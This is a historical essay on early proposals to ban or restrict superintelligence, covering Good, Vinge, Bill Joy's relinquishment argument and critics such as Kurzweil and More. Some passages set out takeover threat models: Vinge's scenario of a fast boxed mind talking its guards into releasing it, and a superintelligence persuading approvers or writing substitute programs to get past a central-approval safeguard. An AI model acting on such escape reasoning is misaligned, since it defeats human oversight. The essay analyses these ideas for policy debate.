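# Early proposals to ban superintelligence, 2000 to 2014, and how they were received

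## The idea of forbidding machines more intelligent than people

Between 2000 and 2014 a small number of engineers, writers, lawyers and AI researchers argued that societies should restrict or forbid building machines far more intelligent than people. Some urged researchers to give up whole technologies. Others wanted treaties, review boards, or limits on computer speed. No such machine existed, and no government adopted a ban. Since 2023 much larger groups have called for a pause or a prohibition, with capable AI systems already in wide use.

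### Terms

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, so a chess computer does not qualify, however well it plays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need not be as capable. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term for a machine that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones that are new to it. The paper contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of work, such as chess or arithmetic.

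Most advocates of a ban worried about AGI, even though it might be no cleverer than a competent person, because they expected it to lead quickly to superintelligence. They expected this to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design and each improved version improves itself further. Sotala and Yampolskiy list several ways a sudden jump could happen. A conceptual breakthrough might let AGIs run on far less hardware, AGIs might use fast computers to design faster ones, or they might cross a threshold beyond which they can rapidly rewrite their own software. Copies would also be cheap, even if the first machine had been expensive.

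What a law would have to forbid depends heavily on how quickly a superhuman machine would follow a human-level one. Legislators can wait to see what the human-level machine does if the gap is decades, but if it is a few weeks, a prohibition has to cover machines (and perhaps research) that have not yet harmed anyone.

"Stopping" can also mean several things. A ban forbids the machine indefinitely. A moratorium halts work for a set time or until stated conditions are met, so someone who supports one may still want the machine built eventually. Regulation lets work continue under rules, such as a licence or an inspection, though rules can be strict enough to amount to a ban. Individual scientists can also refuse to take part on grounds of conscience and urge colleagues to do the same, but they have no power over those who carry on. That is a serious weakness if one successful builder is enough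 to cause the disaster.

### Butler, Good, Weizenbaum and Vinge

Four writers stated parts of the idea before 2000. Only the earliest, Samuel Butler, called for a prohibition, and he was probably joking.

Butler was an English writer then living in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, addressed to *The Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius", applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that all machines descend from the lever, that watches evolved from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals. People were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that he thought would in time serve the machines as intellect had served humanity. He expected people to live comfortably as a result. Machines would keep them roughly as people keep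 horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce.

In the last full paragraph, Butler rejects all this and declares that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". He calls for every machine to be destroyed and for humanity to return to its primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers, the objection proves that the servitude has already begun.

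Butler's 1863 letter to *The Press* is hard to read as policy. In it he imagines the human race longing for a "fertile union between two steam engines", and he ends by presenting the subject, free of charge, to the local Philosophical Society. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). On 11 May 1872 he wrote to Charles Darwin that its chapter on machines only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. He was explaining the novel, nine years after writing to *The Press*, so the remark doesn't quite settle what he had meant in 1863. But he also suggested that people may come to depend on machines and lose the power to stop before they notice that they want to, and that idea has lasted better than the joke. The computer scientist Alan Turing took the prospect seriously enough to cite *Erewhon* in 1951, when he said that at some stage "we should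 have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*).

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought the step from ordinary to superhuman ability would be short, because he guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

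The first steps of this argument are hard to fault, given the definition, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make at least one more possible, on average. If each made only half of another possible, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on would add up to 2, and the process would die out. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, objected similarly that computers that design computers might speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast a computer can be, and "we'd just get there a bit faster". Good didn't estimate how much further improvement each step would allow, and nobody in 1965 could have.

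*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) favours building such a machine rather than prohibiting it. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, James Barrat interprets this to mean that only better thinking could rescue people from nuclear weapons, war and pollution. Barrat also points out that people often omit the end of Good's best-known sentence. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd reassurance, because it relies on the machine to provide the method for controlling it.

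Good later changed his mind about the danger. In a biographical note he wrote for an award ceremony in 1998, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got it from Good's longtime assistant. Good still did not ask for a ban. He thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

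Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried instead about the tasks people might give to computers. In 1966 he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and it disturbed him that people credited it with understanding. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. He thought they could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes get the answer right, but on grounds that no human being should accept. He concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

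Readers sometimes took this for a claim that machines could never be very intelligent. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name, read the book that way in a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own text, in which he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer might in principle become. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns, however intelligent it became. McCarthy could see no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that patients treated by a program would come to see themselves as objects.

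In the book, Weizenbaum objected to some research as well as some uses. He wanted scientists to renounce projects that amount to an attack on life or that substitute a machine for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that are not entirely foreseeable. This was the closest any of the four came to seriously proposing that work stop, but it was a plea for individuals to refuse. He said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to say no when an inner voice told them an act was wrong.

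Bruce Buchanan, in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), objected to both the criteria and the reliance on conscience. He argued that the criteria are too broad, since almost any interesting research in energy, transport or communication has effects that nobody can foresee. He also thought that an appeal to conscience gives others little assurance, because nobody knows what another person's conscience tells them. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, was most troubled by Weizenbaum's suggestion that a decision to halt dangerous research might need no stated justification. If scientists don't give reasons for stopping or for continuing, he asked, how can the public and its legislators decide sensibly? He preferred to make programs that can show their reasoning, so that a competent manager can overrule them. Buchanan seems plainly right about the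 need for reasons, at least for anyone who wants a law. Intuition can be enough for a scientist who privately refuses to do the research, but a prohibition has to persuade people who don't share that intuition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, directly considered a legal ban on superhuman machines and thought it would fail. He presented his argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

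Vernor Vinge argued that all advances in automation bring such compelling economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

Vinge's first claim is much better supported than his second. If one country forbids a useful machine and its rivals do not, the rivals gain, and the machine gets built anyway. The second claim concerns a world in which all governments want to stop. Competition explains why each of them would be tempted to cheat on an agreement, but not whether they could do so without being caught. That depends on what it takes to build the machine, since a vast factory is easier to find than a few programmers with ordinary computers. Vinge does not discuss this in his passage on laws,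 though anyone who proposes a ban needs to address it.

AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He did not present this as a difficulty for legislators, but a law against intelligent machines would leave most of these routes untouched, and some of the work looked like ordinary efforts to improve software and internet access.

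Vinge also did not expect a superhuman machine to stay locked up. He asked readers to imagine themselves as a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about thirty seconds for the guards. He thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought rules built into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. He nonetheless said that he was not proposing less money for AI research. He thought people could still influence the conditions under which the Singularity began, and he hoped that research on combining human and machine abilities might lead to a better version of it.

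### Moore's law and the state of AI around 2000

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, as did many who came after him. This trend is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components manufacturers could fit on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. In a popular version of the law, computing speed doubles every 18 months. At that rate computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years, a thousand times in fifteen and a million times in thirty.

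Moore's law describes what the chip industry has achieved, and no law of physics guarantees that it will continue. Chipmakers kept up with it by paying for new research and increasingly expensive factories, which is why some later writers thought governments could halt it.

Given a doubling time for computing power, an estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date when hardware will match it. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, a gap of ten doublings, or fifteen years, which gives 2007. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, and that the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. That is about 33 doublings, which gives a date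 around 2042. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Even if the trend were certain, the date would still be uncertain by several decades, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does.

An intelligent machine needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Vinge granted that this software would be tricky to write and would involve many false starts, and he inferred that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, limiting hardware might delay superintelligence, even if nobody knew how its programs would work. People who think a clever enough program could run on modest machines have much less reason to hope for this.

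Wikipedia also gives a more dramatic calculation based on Moore's law, with a warning that it is oversimplified. If machines as able as human engineers took over the design of computers, the first doubling of speed might take them 18 months. They would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to 36 months, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would intervene well before then. Moore was among those who doubted that such a singularity would occur.

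AI in 2000 showed little sign of approaching superintelligence. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. Other programs also did one job each. Some recognised speech or handwriting, with frequent errors, and others helped banks judge credit applications. No laboratory had a system that could take on an unfamiliar task as a person can, and nobody knew how to begin building the superintelligence that a ban would have forbidden.

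This partly explains who talked about the danger. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had extended Moore's law back to machines built before the chip, and forecast that robots would begin to develop into new artificial species around 2030 to 2040. Vinge had readers in science fiction and on the internet. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, had begun to write essays about a future war over such machines. Most of their colleagues in AI had more immediate problems to work on. In 2000, Bill Joy, a software engineer, brought the call to give up the research altogether to a wide public.

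## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, 2000

Bill Joy wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and in 2000 was its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) might cause human extinction. The only realistic response he could see was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

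### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dated his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for blind people, was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him a partial manuscript of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

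One passage in it troubled Joy most. It describes what might happen if machines could do everything better than people can. People might let the machines make the decisions. They would accept one machine decision after another because the results were better, until society had become too complicated for anyone else to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Alternatively, people might keep control, but a small elite would own the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a kind one might keep them healthy, occupied and without purpose, like domestic animals.

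The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Kurzweil names Kaczynski only on the following page, and Joy began handing the book to friends to watch their reactions when they found out. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Butler had made much the same point about dependence on machines in 1863.

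Joy found another account of how machines could displace people in *Robot*, a book by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, although their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly more effective. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He added that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

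In both arguments, people lose control, or their livelihood, through a series of choices that each look sensible, with no need for a terrorist or a laboratory accident. Kurzweil offered a happier prospect, in which people download their minds into machines and live almost for ever. This did not console Joy, who thought a robotic existence would probably not be human in any sense that we understand.

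Joy, who designed microprocessors, had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010. After a physicist told him in 1999 that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, had become practical, he expected another thirty years of progress. Machines in 2030 would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

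That is a forecast about hardware, and Joy gives no comparable account of the software. He says that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that after twenty years he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted. He concludes that people overestimate their design abilities, and that the robots will therefore probably turn out worse than their makers expect. A sceptic could use the same experience to doubt that the robots would arrive by 2030.

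### Self-replication and knowledge

Joy's main argument was that the products of all three technologies can copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". If a device and each of its copies made one new copy every hour, there would be more than a billion devices after thirty hours. A small accident or a single malicious act could therefore grow into a disaster that nobody could contain.

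Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought it would let individuals do a kind of harm that only states had been able to do. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, while governments had developed most of the older weapons in their own laboratories. Joy thought this made the new technologies harder to stop, because they did not divide neatly into military and civilian work.

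Joy was most specific about the disasters that did not involve intelligent machines. He feared that genetic engineering could be used to create a plague, like the one a vengeful biologist releases in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. For nanotechnology, he cited Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the subject famous. Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce all living things to dust within days. Specialists called this the grey goo problem.

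The argument fits genetic engineering best, since organisms already reproduce and a biology laboratory can be small. It fits robots rather badly, because a robot needs motors, metal and chips, and somebody has to run the factories. Joy passes over this difficulty in one sentence, saying that the first intelligent robot would be "only a small step" away from a whole species of them. He overlooked a better case, an intelligent program, which could be copied as easily as any other file, without a factory. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and he does discuss copying within them, but he says that at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network. He was thinking of viruses, and did not consider what would happen if the program being copied were as intelligent as the robots he feared.

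Intelligent machines dominate the opening of the article, where Joy explains why he became alarmed, but play a smaller part in the rest. Superintelligence in the strict sense hardly appears outside a phrase he quotes from Moravec. He mentions neither Good nor Vinge, and does not use the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wanted people to give up a group of technologies that included intelligent robots, and a reader who did not believe in the robots could still accept most of his case.

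Joy quoted two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of nearly 50 percent, though he added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Leslie's figure comes from a 1996 book about human extinction in general, not the danger from robots in particular. Joy added in a note that Leslie thought the risk was substantially higher for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". Roughly, the argument is that if humanity had a very long future, people alive today would be among the earliest humans ever to live. Carter thought we should hesitate to believe we are so exceptional, and should therefore raise whatever estimate of the danger we began with. Both figures are guesses by thoughtful people, and they give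 some reason to take extinction seriously but don't help decide which of the three technologies to stop.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy rejected the alternatives before he turned to relinquishment. Some people proposed to colonise space, but Joy objected that this would leave most of humanity behind and that the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a shield might attack what it was supposed to protect, as human immune systems sometimes do. He thought shields against robots and engineered organisms had the same defect, and that nobody could build them in time.

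To show that relinquishment was possible, Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". It would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, because inspectors would have to visit commercial firms as well as military sites. They would also have to examine what people did on computer networks. Firms would resist revealing their secrets to inspectors, so governments would have to offer them new forms of intellectual property protection. Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and that they would object strongly.

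He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice. This resembles Weizenbaum's appeal to conscience, with the important difference that people could report violations to inspectors.

Joy never specifies what work people should relinquish in any of his three fields, though he rightly says that verification is harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work. He does not object to genetically engineered rice with added vitamin A, if its makers develop it carefully. In robotics, a law might forbid robots that build robots, programs of human-level ability, or the faster chips that he thinks would make both possible. Sun, his employer, was designing faster chips at the time. Joy writes that he would be obliged to stop his work on reliable software if he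 came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he can imagine such a day.

### The Stanford debate

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The other speakers included the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly. Kelly later wrote in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, published on The Technium, that "the question was serious". *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had founded, called the discussion the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

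According to an audience member's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Hofstadter said he had deliberately filled the panel with people who took the possibility of such machines seriously, because he did not want another argument about whether a computer could be conscious. Between 700 and 800 people came, more than the hall could hold.

Moravec gave the most direct answer to relinquishment. In organism.earth's partial transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a speaker who is evidently Moravec starts from Joy's own premise that these technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, and concludes that "the possibility of stopping them is essentially zero". He argues that a company that makes one process slightly better grows at its competitors' expense, and recalls the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate"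 from American industry in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were winning.

Joy's proposal faces a difficulty, because the easier it is for a few people with the right knowledge to cause a catastrophe, the more urgent a ban becomes and the harder it is for inspectors to enforce. Joy can reply that small groups would build on published research and commercial equipment, so slowing the large laboratories would slow them too. That reply is quite good for a technology that nobody has yet developed, but much weaker once the knowledge has been published.

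The Stanford speaker expected society to cope in another way, by containing the damage. He pointed out that anyone can learn to make dynamite, yet societies have found ways to limit the harm. If someone released an engineered disease, it might do considerable harm, but a thousand times as many people as had made it would then work on defeating it. This defence would start only after the attack, and Joy had already argued in his article that with some accidents, people who wait to do the right thing "may lose the chance to do it at all".

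The robots Moravec described in the same talk still had far to go. His machines could perform about a billion instructions per second, which he compared to the nervous system of a guppy. Research robots that navigated corridors got lost or stuck about once a day. He was planning a robot vacuum cleaner for before 2010, and he thought later generations, which would learn, imitate and finally reason, would take thirty or forty years.

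The exchanges became personal. According to the Integrity Papers, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all software and hardware development because it might harm the world. The audience laughed, and Joy looked hurt. When Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle avoided the question. Shortly before the end, Kurzweil granted that completely unrestrained development of everything was probably naive, and that some caution would be wise. The writer plainly liked Joy and may have exaggerated this concession, but it agrees with what Kurzweil published that autumn.

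### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the danger. He had helped persuade Joy of it, and in public discussions he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He considered these sceptics short-sighted because they assumed that progress would continue at its current rate. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring as much change as 20,000 years at that rate.

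He objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, because it was the result of miniaturisation, which countless firms and laboratories were pursuing for their own reasons. In his view, a country that refused to take part would commit economic suicide, and people with cancer would go without treatments. He also argued that banning a broad field would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. The lawyer John McGinnis later made a related objection, that a ban favours the rivals of whoever obeys it.

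In support, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski again, calling him "one observer," on how modern technology forms a single system, so that people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad ones. Kurzweil concluded that people would have to keep the whole system, whereas Kaczynski had wanted them to get rid of it.

Joy's best answer to the claim of inevitability, already in his article, is that no implacable enemy was forcing anyone to build these technologies, as Hitler had seemed to force the physicists who built the atomic bomb. People were acting from habit, desire and commercial competition. Kurzweil shows that the incentives are strong, but laws can change incentives. His warning about underground work is harder to answer for biology, where a hidden laboratory might be enough. For AI, the force of the warning depends on how much equipment the work needs, which nobody could say in 2000. Kurzweil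 also assumes that work would continue underground "unimpeded", but a secret group would lose most of its customers, investors, suppliers and colleagues, which would very likely slow it down.

Kurzweil accepted some prohibition and thought the disagreement was about how broad it should be. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular dangerous designs and lets the rest of the field go on. He gave two examples from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline against developing physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A stricter rule would forbid any self-copying device that carries its own instructions for copying. Merkle had worked out a design to satisfy the stricter rule, the "broadcast architecture", in which each device must get the instructions from a secure central computer that can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted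 regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted police surveillance.

He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. They copy themselves and had once seemed able to destroy the networks they lived in, but he estimated that the damage they did was worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit from computers. He added that society would respond far more vigorously if computer viruses could kill people. That may be so, but antivirus companies usually learn about a new virus because it has infected somebody's computer, and their customers can then restore a damaged machine from a backup. The success of antivirus software gives little reassurance about the replicators Joy feared, because their first release might leave no chance to recover.

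### Fine-grained relinquishment applied to AI

Kurzweil gave no example of what his policy would forbid in AI, but his rules for nanotechnology suggest some.

The software counterpart of the Foresight guideline would be a rule against programs that can copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission. Such a rule is clear enough to become law, and it would affect almost no AI research. It would also leave superintelligence legal, as long as the machine stayed where its owner put it. Vinge had doubted that it would stay there, because a mind so much faster than its guards could probably persuade them to let it out.

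A rule modelled on the broadcast architecture would go further. Programs could not hold the means to copy or redesign themselves, and every copy or change would need outside approval. The rule would outlaw the simplest form of intelligence explosion, in which a machine rewrites itself unaided, but chess computers and speech recognisers could operate as before.

But a machine could advise its engineers on how to build a better one, which could advise them in turn. If they took the advice, the process that Good described would go ahead somewhat more slowly, with people approving every step and no machine changing its own program. The central computer is also a weaker safeguard here. A microscopic assembler cannot persuade anyone to send it instructions, but a superintelligence might persuade the people in charge of approvals, or write a new program that does the same work as its own. Inspectors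 would have trouble recognising an offence, because programs that write or translate other programs are among the most ordinary tools in computing.

To close these gaps, legislators would have to forbid machines above a certain level of general ability, which they would need a way to measure. The rule would no longer be fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense, because it would forbid what many AI researchers hoped to achieve. His approach works where engineers can separate the dangerous property from the useful one. For example, a nanomachine can be useful without being able to reproduce in the wild. But what frightened Joy about superintelligence was the intelligence, which is also what would make it useful. Kurzweil would not have counted this as a failure, since he looked forward to machines that surpass people and expected people to merge with them.

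### Max More on practicability and ethics

The philosopher Max More replied for Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) opens by accusing Joy of ignorance. More complained that Joy had read almost none of the people who had worked on these questions for years, and that he gave the Foresight Institute no credit for planning against the dangers of nanotechnology. He also complained that Joy had never contacted Extropy Institute, whose members had written about such dangers since 1988.

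More was partly right, because Joy's treatment of AI rests on very few authors. But Joy discusses Drexler's warnings and safeguards at length, mentions the founding of the Foresight Institute, and cites a paper on regulating nanotechnology. More also wrote, incorrectly, that the conversation in the bar was between Kurzweil and Moravec, when it was between Kurzweil and Searle. He claimed that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with machines, but Joy does. Joy's argument could also be sound even if he had not read the earlier literature.

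More's practical objection is stronger. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offer them great medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Unlike Kurzweil, he admitted that careless or hostile developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment. Extropy Institute therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences.

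More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a person should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. Relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and required little sacrifice. More argued that neither condition held. He thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of success, and that partial relinquishment would increase the danger by disarming responsible people while leaving the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also thought the sacrifice would be enormous, because billions of people would go on dying from diseases that the new technologies might cure.

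Joy has a good answer to the charge of disarmament in the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for anyone else. It had realised that the weapons took enormous effort to invent but would be easy to copy, so its enemies would eventually get them from its own research. If the same is true of a dangerous AI program, which a spy could steal or a competitor could imitate, a country does not necessarily make itself safer by building it first. The answer fails if a rival can make the discovery just as well alone. More's claim about six billion people would count equally against any criminal law, since none has ever had everybody's agreement.

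Part of the disagreement was about values, which evidence could not have settled. More wrote that mere survival did not satisfy him. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he also valued the search for knowledge and the drive to go beyond human limits. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that was already killing everyone, one at a time. Joy valued the people who would live later and thought near-immortality was a poor reason to endanger them. More's position may reasonably appeal to someone who expects to die in forty years, but acting on it would expose a great many people to a risk for the sake of an ambition they may not share.

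More's tone obscures how much he conceded about AI. He thought genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and Extropy Institute called for more thought about how to limit an independent superintelligence. His main remedy was for people to absorb each advance into their own bodies and organisations, so that the machines "become part of us". This assumes that a brain with electronic attachments would improve as fast as a computer alone, which nobody had shown.

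### Brown and Duguid on what society can stop

John Seely Brown, a former director of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a researcher on the social side of technology, thought that Joy had left society out. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they said that he suffered from tunnel vision. In their view, he followed a technology forward as if nothing around it would react, so it seemed to him out of control and impossible to stop.

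They collected earlier forecasts that had gone wrong in this way. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat every house and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Money, politics, protest and engineering problems had all held nuclear power back.

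Their best example was genetically modified crops, which in the late 1990s had seemed unstoppable to admirers and enemies alike. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian protesters and worried shoppers had forced the industry to retreat. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

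Brown and Duguid used the example of genetically modified crops to argue against Joy's pessimism, but it is at least as damaging to Kurzweil and Moravec. Widespread public opposition had slowed a profitable technology, which anyone who believes technological progress is inevitable must say cannot happen. The example therefore supports Joy's view that relinquishment is possible, even if it makes his alarm look excessive. It is hard to generalise from, because modified crops grow in open fields and need buyers. Shoppers have no such influence over a laboratory that builds an intelligent machine for its own use.

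They also questioned self-replication itself. Thomas Malthus had argued around 1800 that population grows by multiplication and food supply only by addition. If population doubled every 25 years, it would grow 256-fold over two centuries, while food supply would grow ninefold. Population in fact grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus's mistake also helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Like people, artificial replicators need a suitable environment. The early ones would be fragile and survive only in special conditions, so whoever controlled those conditions would control the replicators.

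This is a strong reply to the fear of grey goo but a weaker one to the fear of intelligent software, because millions of connected computers already provide the environment such a program would need. Brown and Duguid noted that users can disconnect or shut down their machines, but Kaczynski's passage had described people who depend on their machines too much to do so.

Brown and Duguid doubted that such a program was coming at all. Computer science, they wrote, was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the common sense, language and social skills of a five-year-old. Robots could not hold a real conversation or learn in any significant way. At a conference on humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. Brown and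 Duguid's description of the machines of the time was fair, but it was a poor guide to later ones, since computers now converse and learn well. They had warned against extending trends without thinking, but were rather too willing to assume that a lack of progress would continue.

Brown and Duguid proposed inventing new institutions. Americans had responded to the upheavals around 1900 with antitrust laws, professional associations and civic organisations, and to nuclear power with new commissions. They thought that individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work was a feeble remedy by comparison. Joy could fairly object that refusal was only part of his plan, that an international inspection regime is an institution, and that Brown and Duguid do not say what their new institutions would be allowed to forbid. Their ending was kinder than More's. They wrote that prophets of doom sometimes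 cause people to prevent it, and they hoped that Joy would be wrong for that reason.

### The nanotechnology law of 2003 and Joy's later career

In October 2000 Joy renewed his call at a Carnegie Mellon conference, in a recorded interview to which the audience could type questions. "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" he asked, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000). The question addressed superintelligence more directly than anything in his list of remedies. Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, responded to the whole discussion by saying that society would not be willing to spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities, though companies have since spent far more than that trying to build machines that do.

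Joy said in 2001 that the high-tech world had hardly responded to him. There had been plenty of essays and at least one crowded debate, but no company or professional body had adopted his proposal to give up dangerous technologies.

The closest thing to an official response was a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, which a US House committee held on 9 April 2003 while Congress was preparing to fund the field. The background paper for members, in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), said that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction but that his article "did energize a debate". It partly credited *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about swarms of predatory nanorobots, with renewing that debate. Joy was not among the four witnesses, but Kurzweil was. He told the committee that giving up nanotechnology,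 as Joy had suggested, would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would require a totalitarian state.

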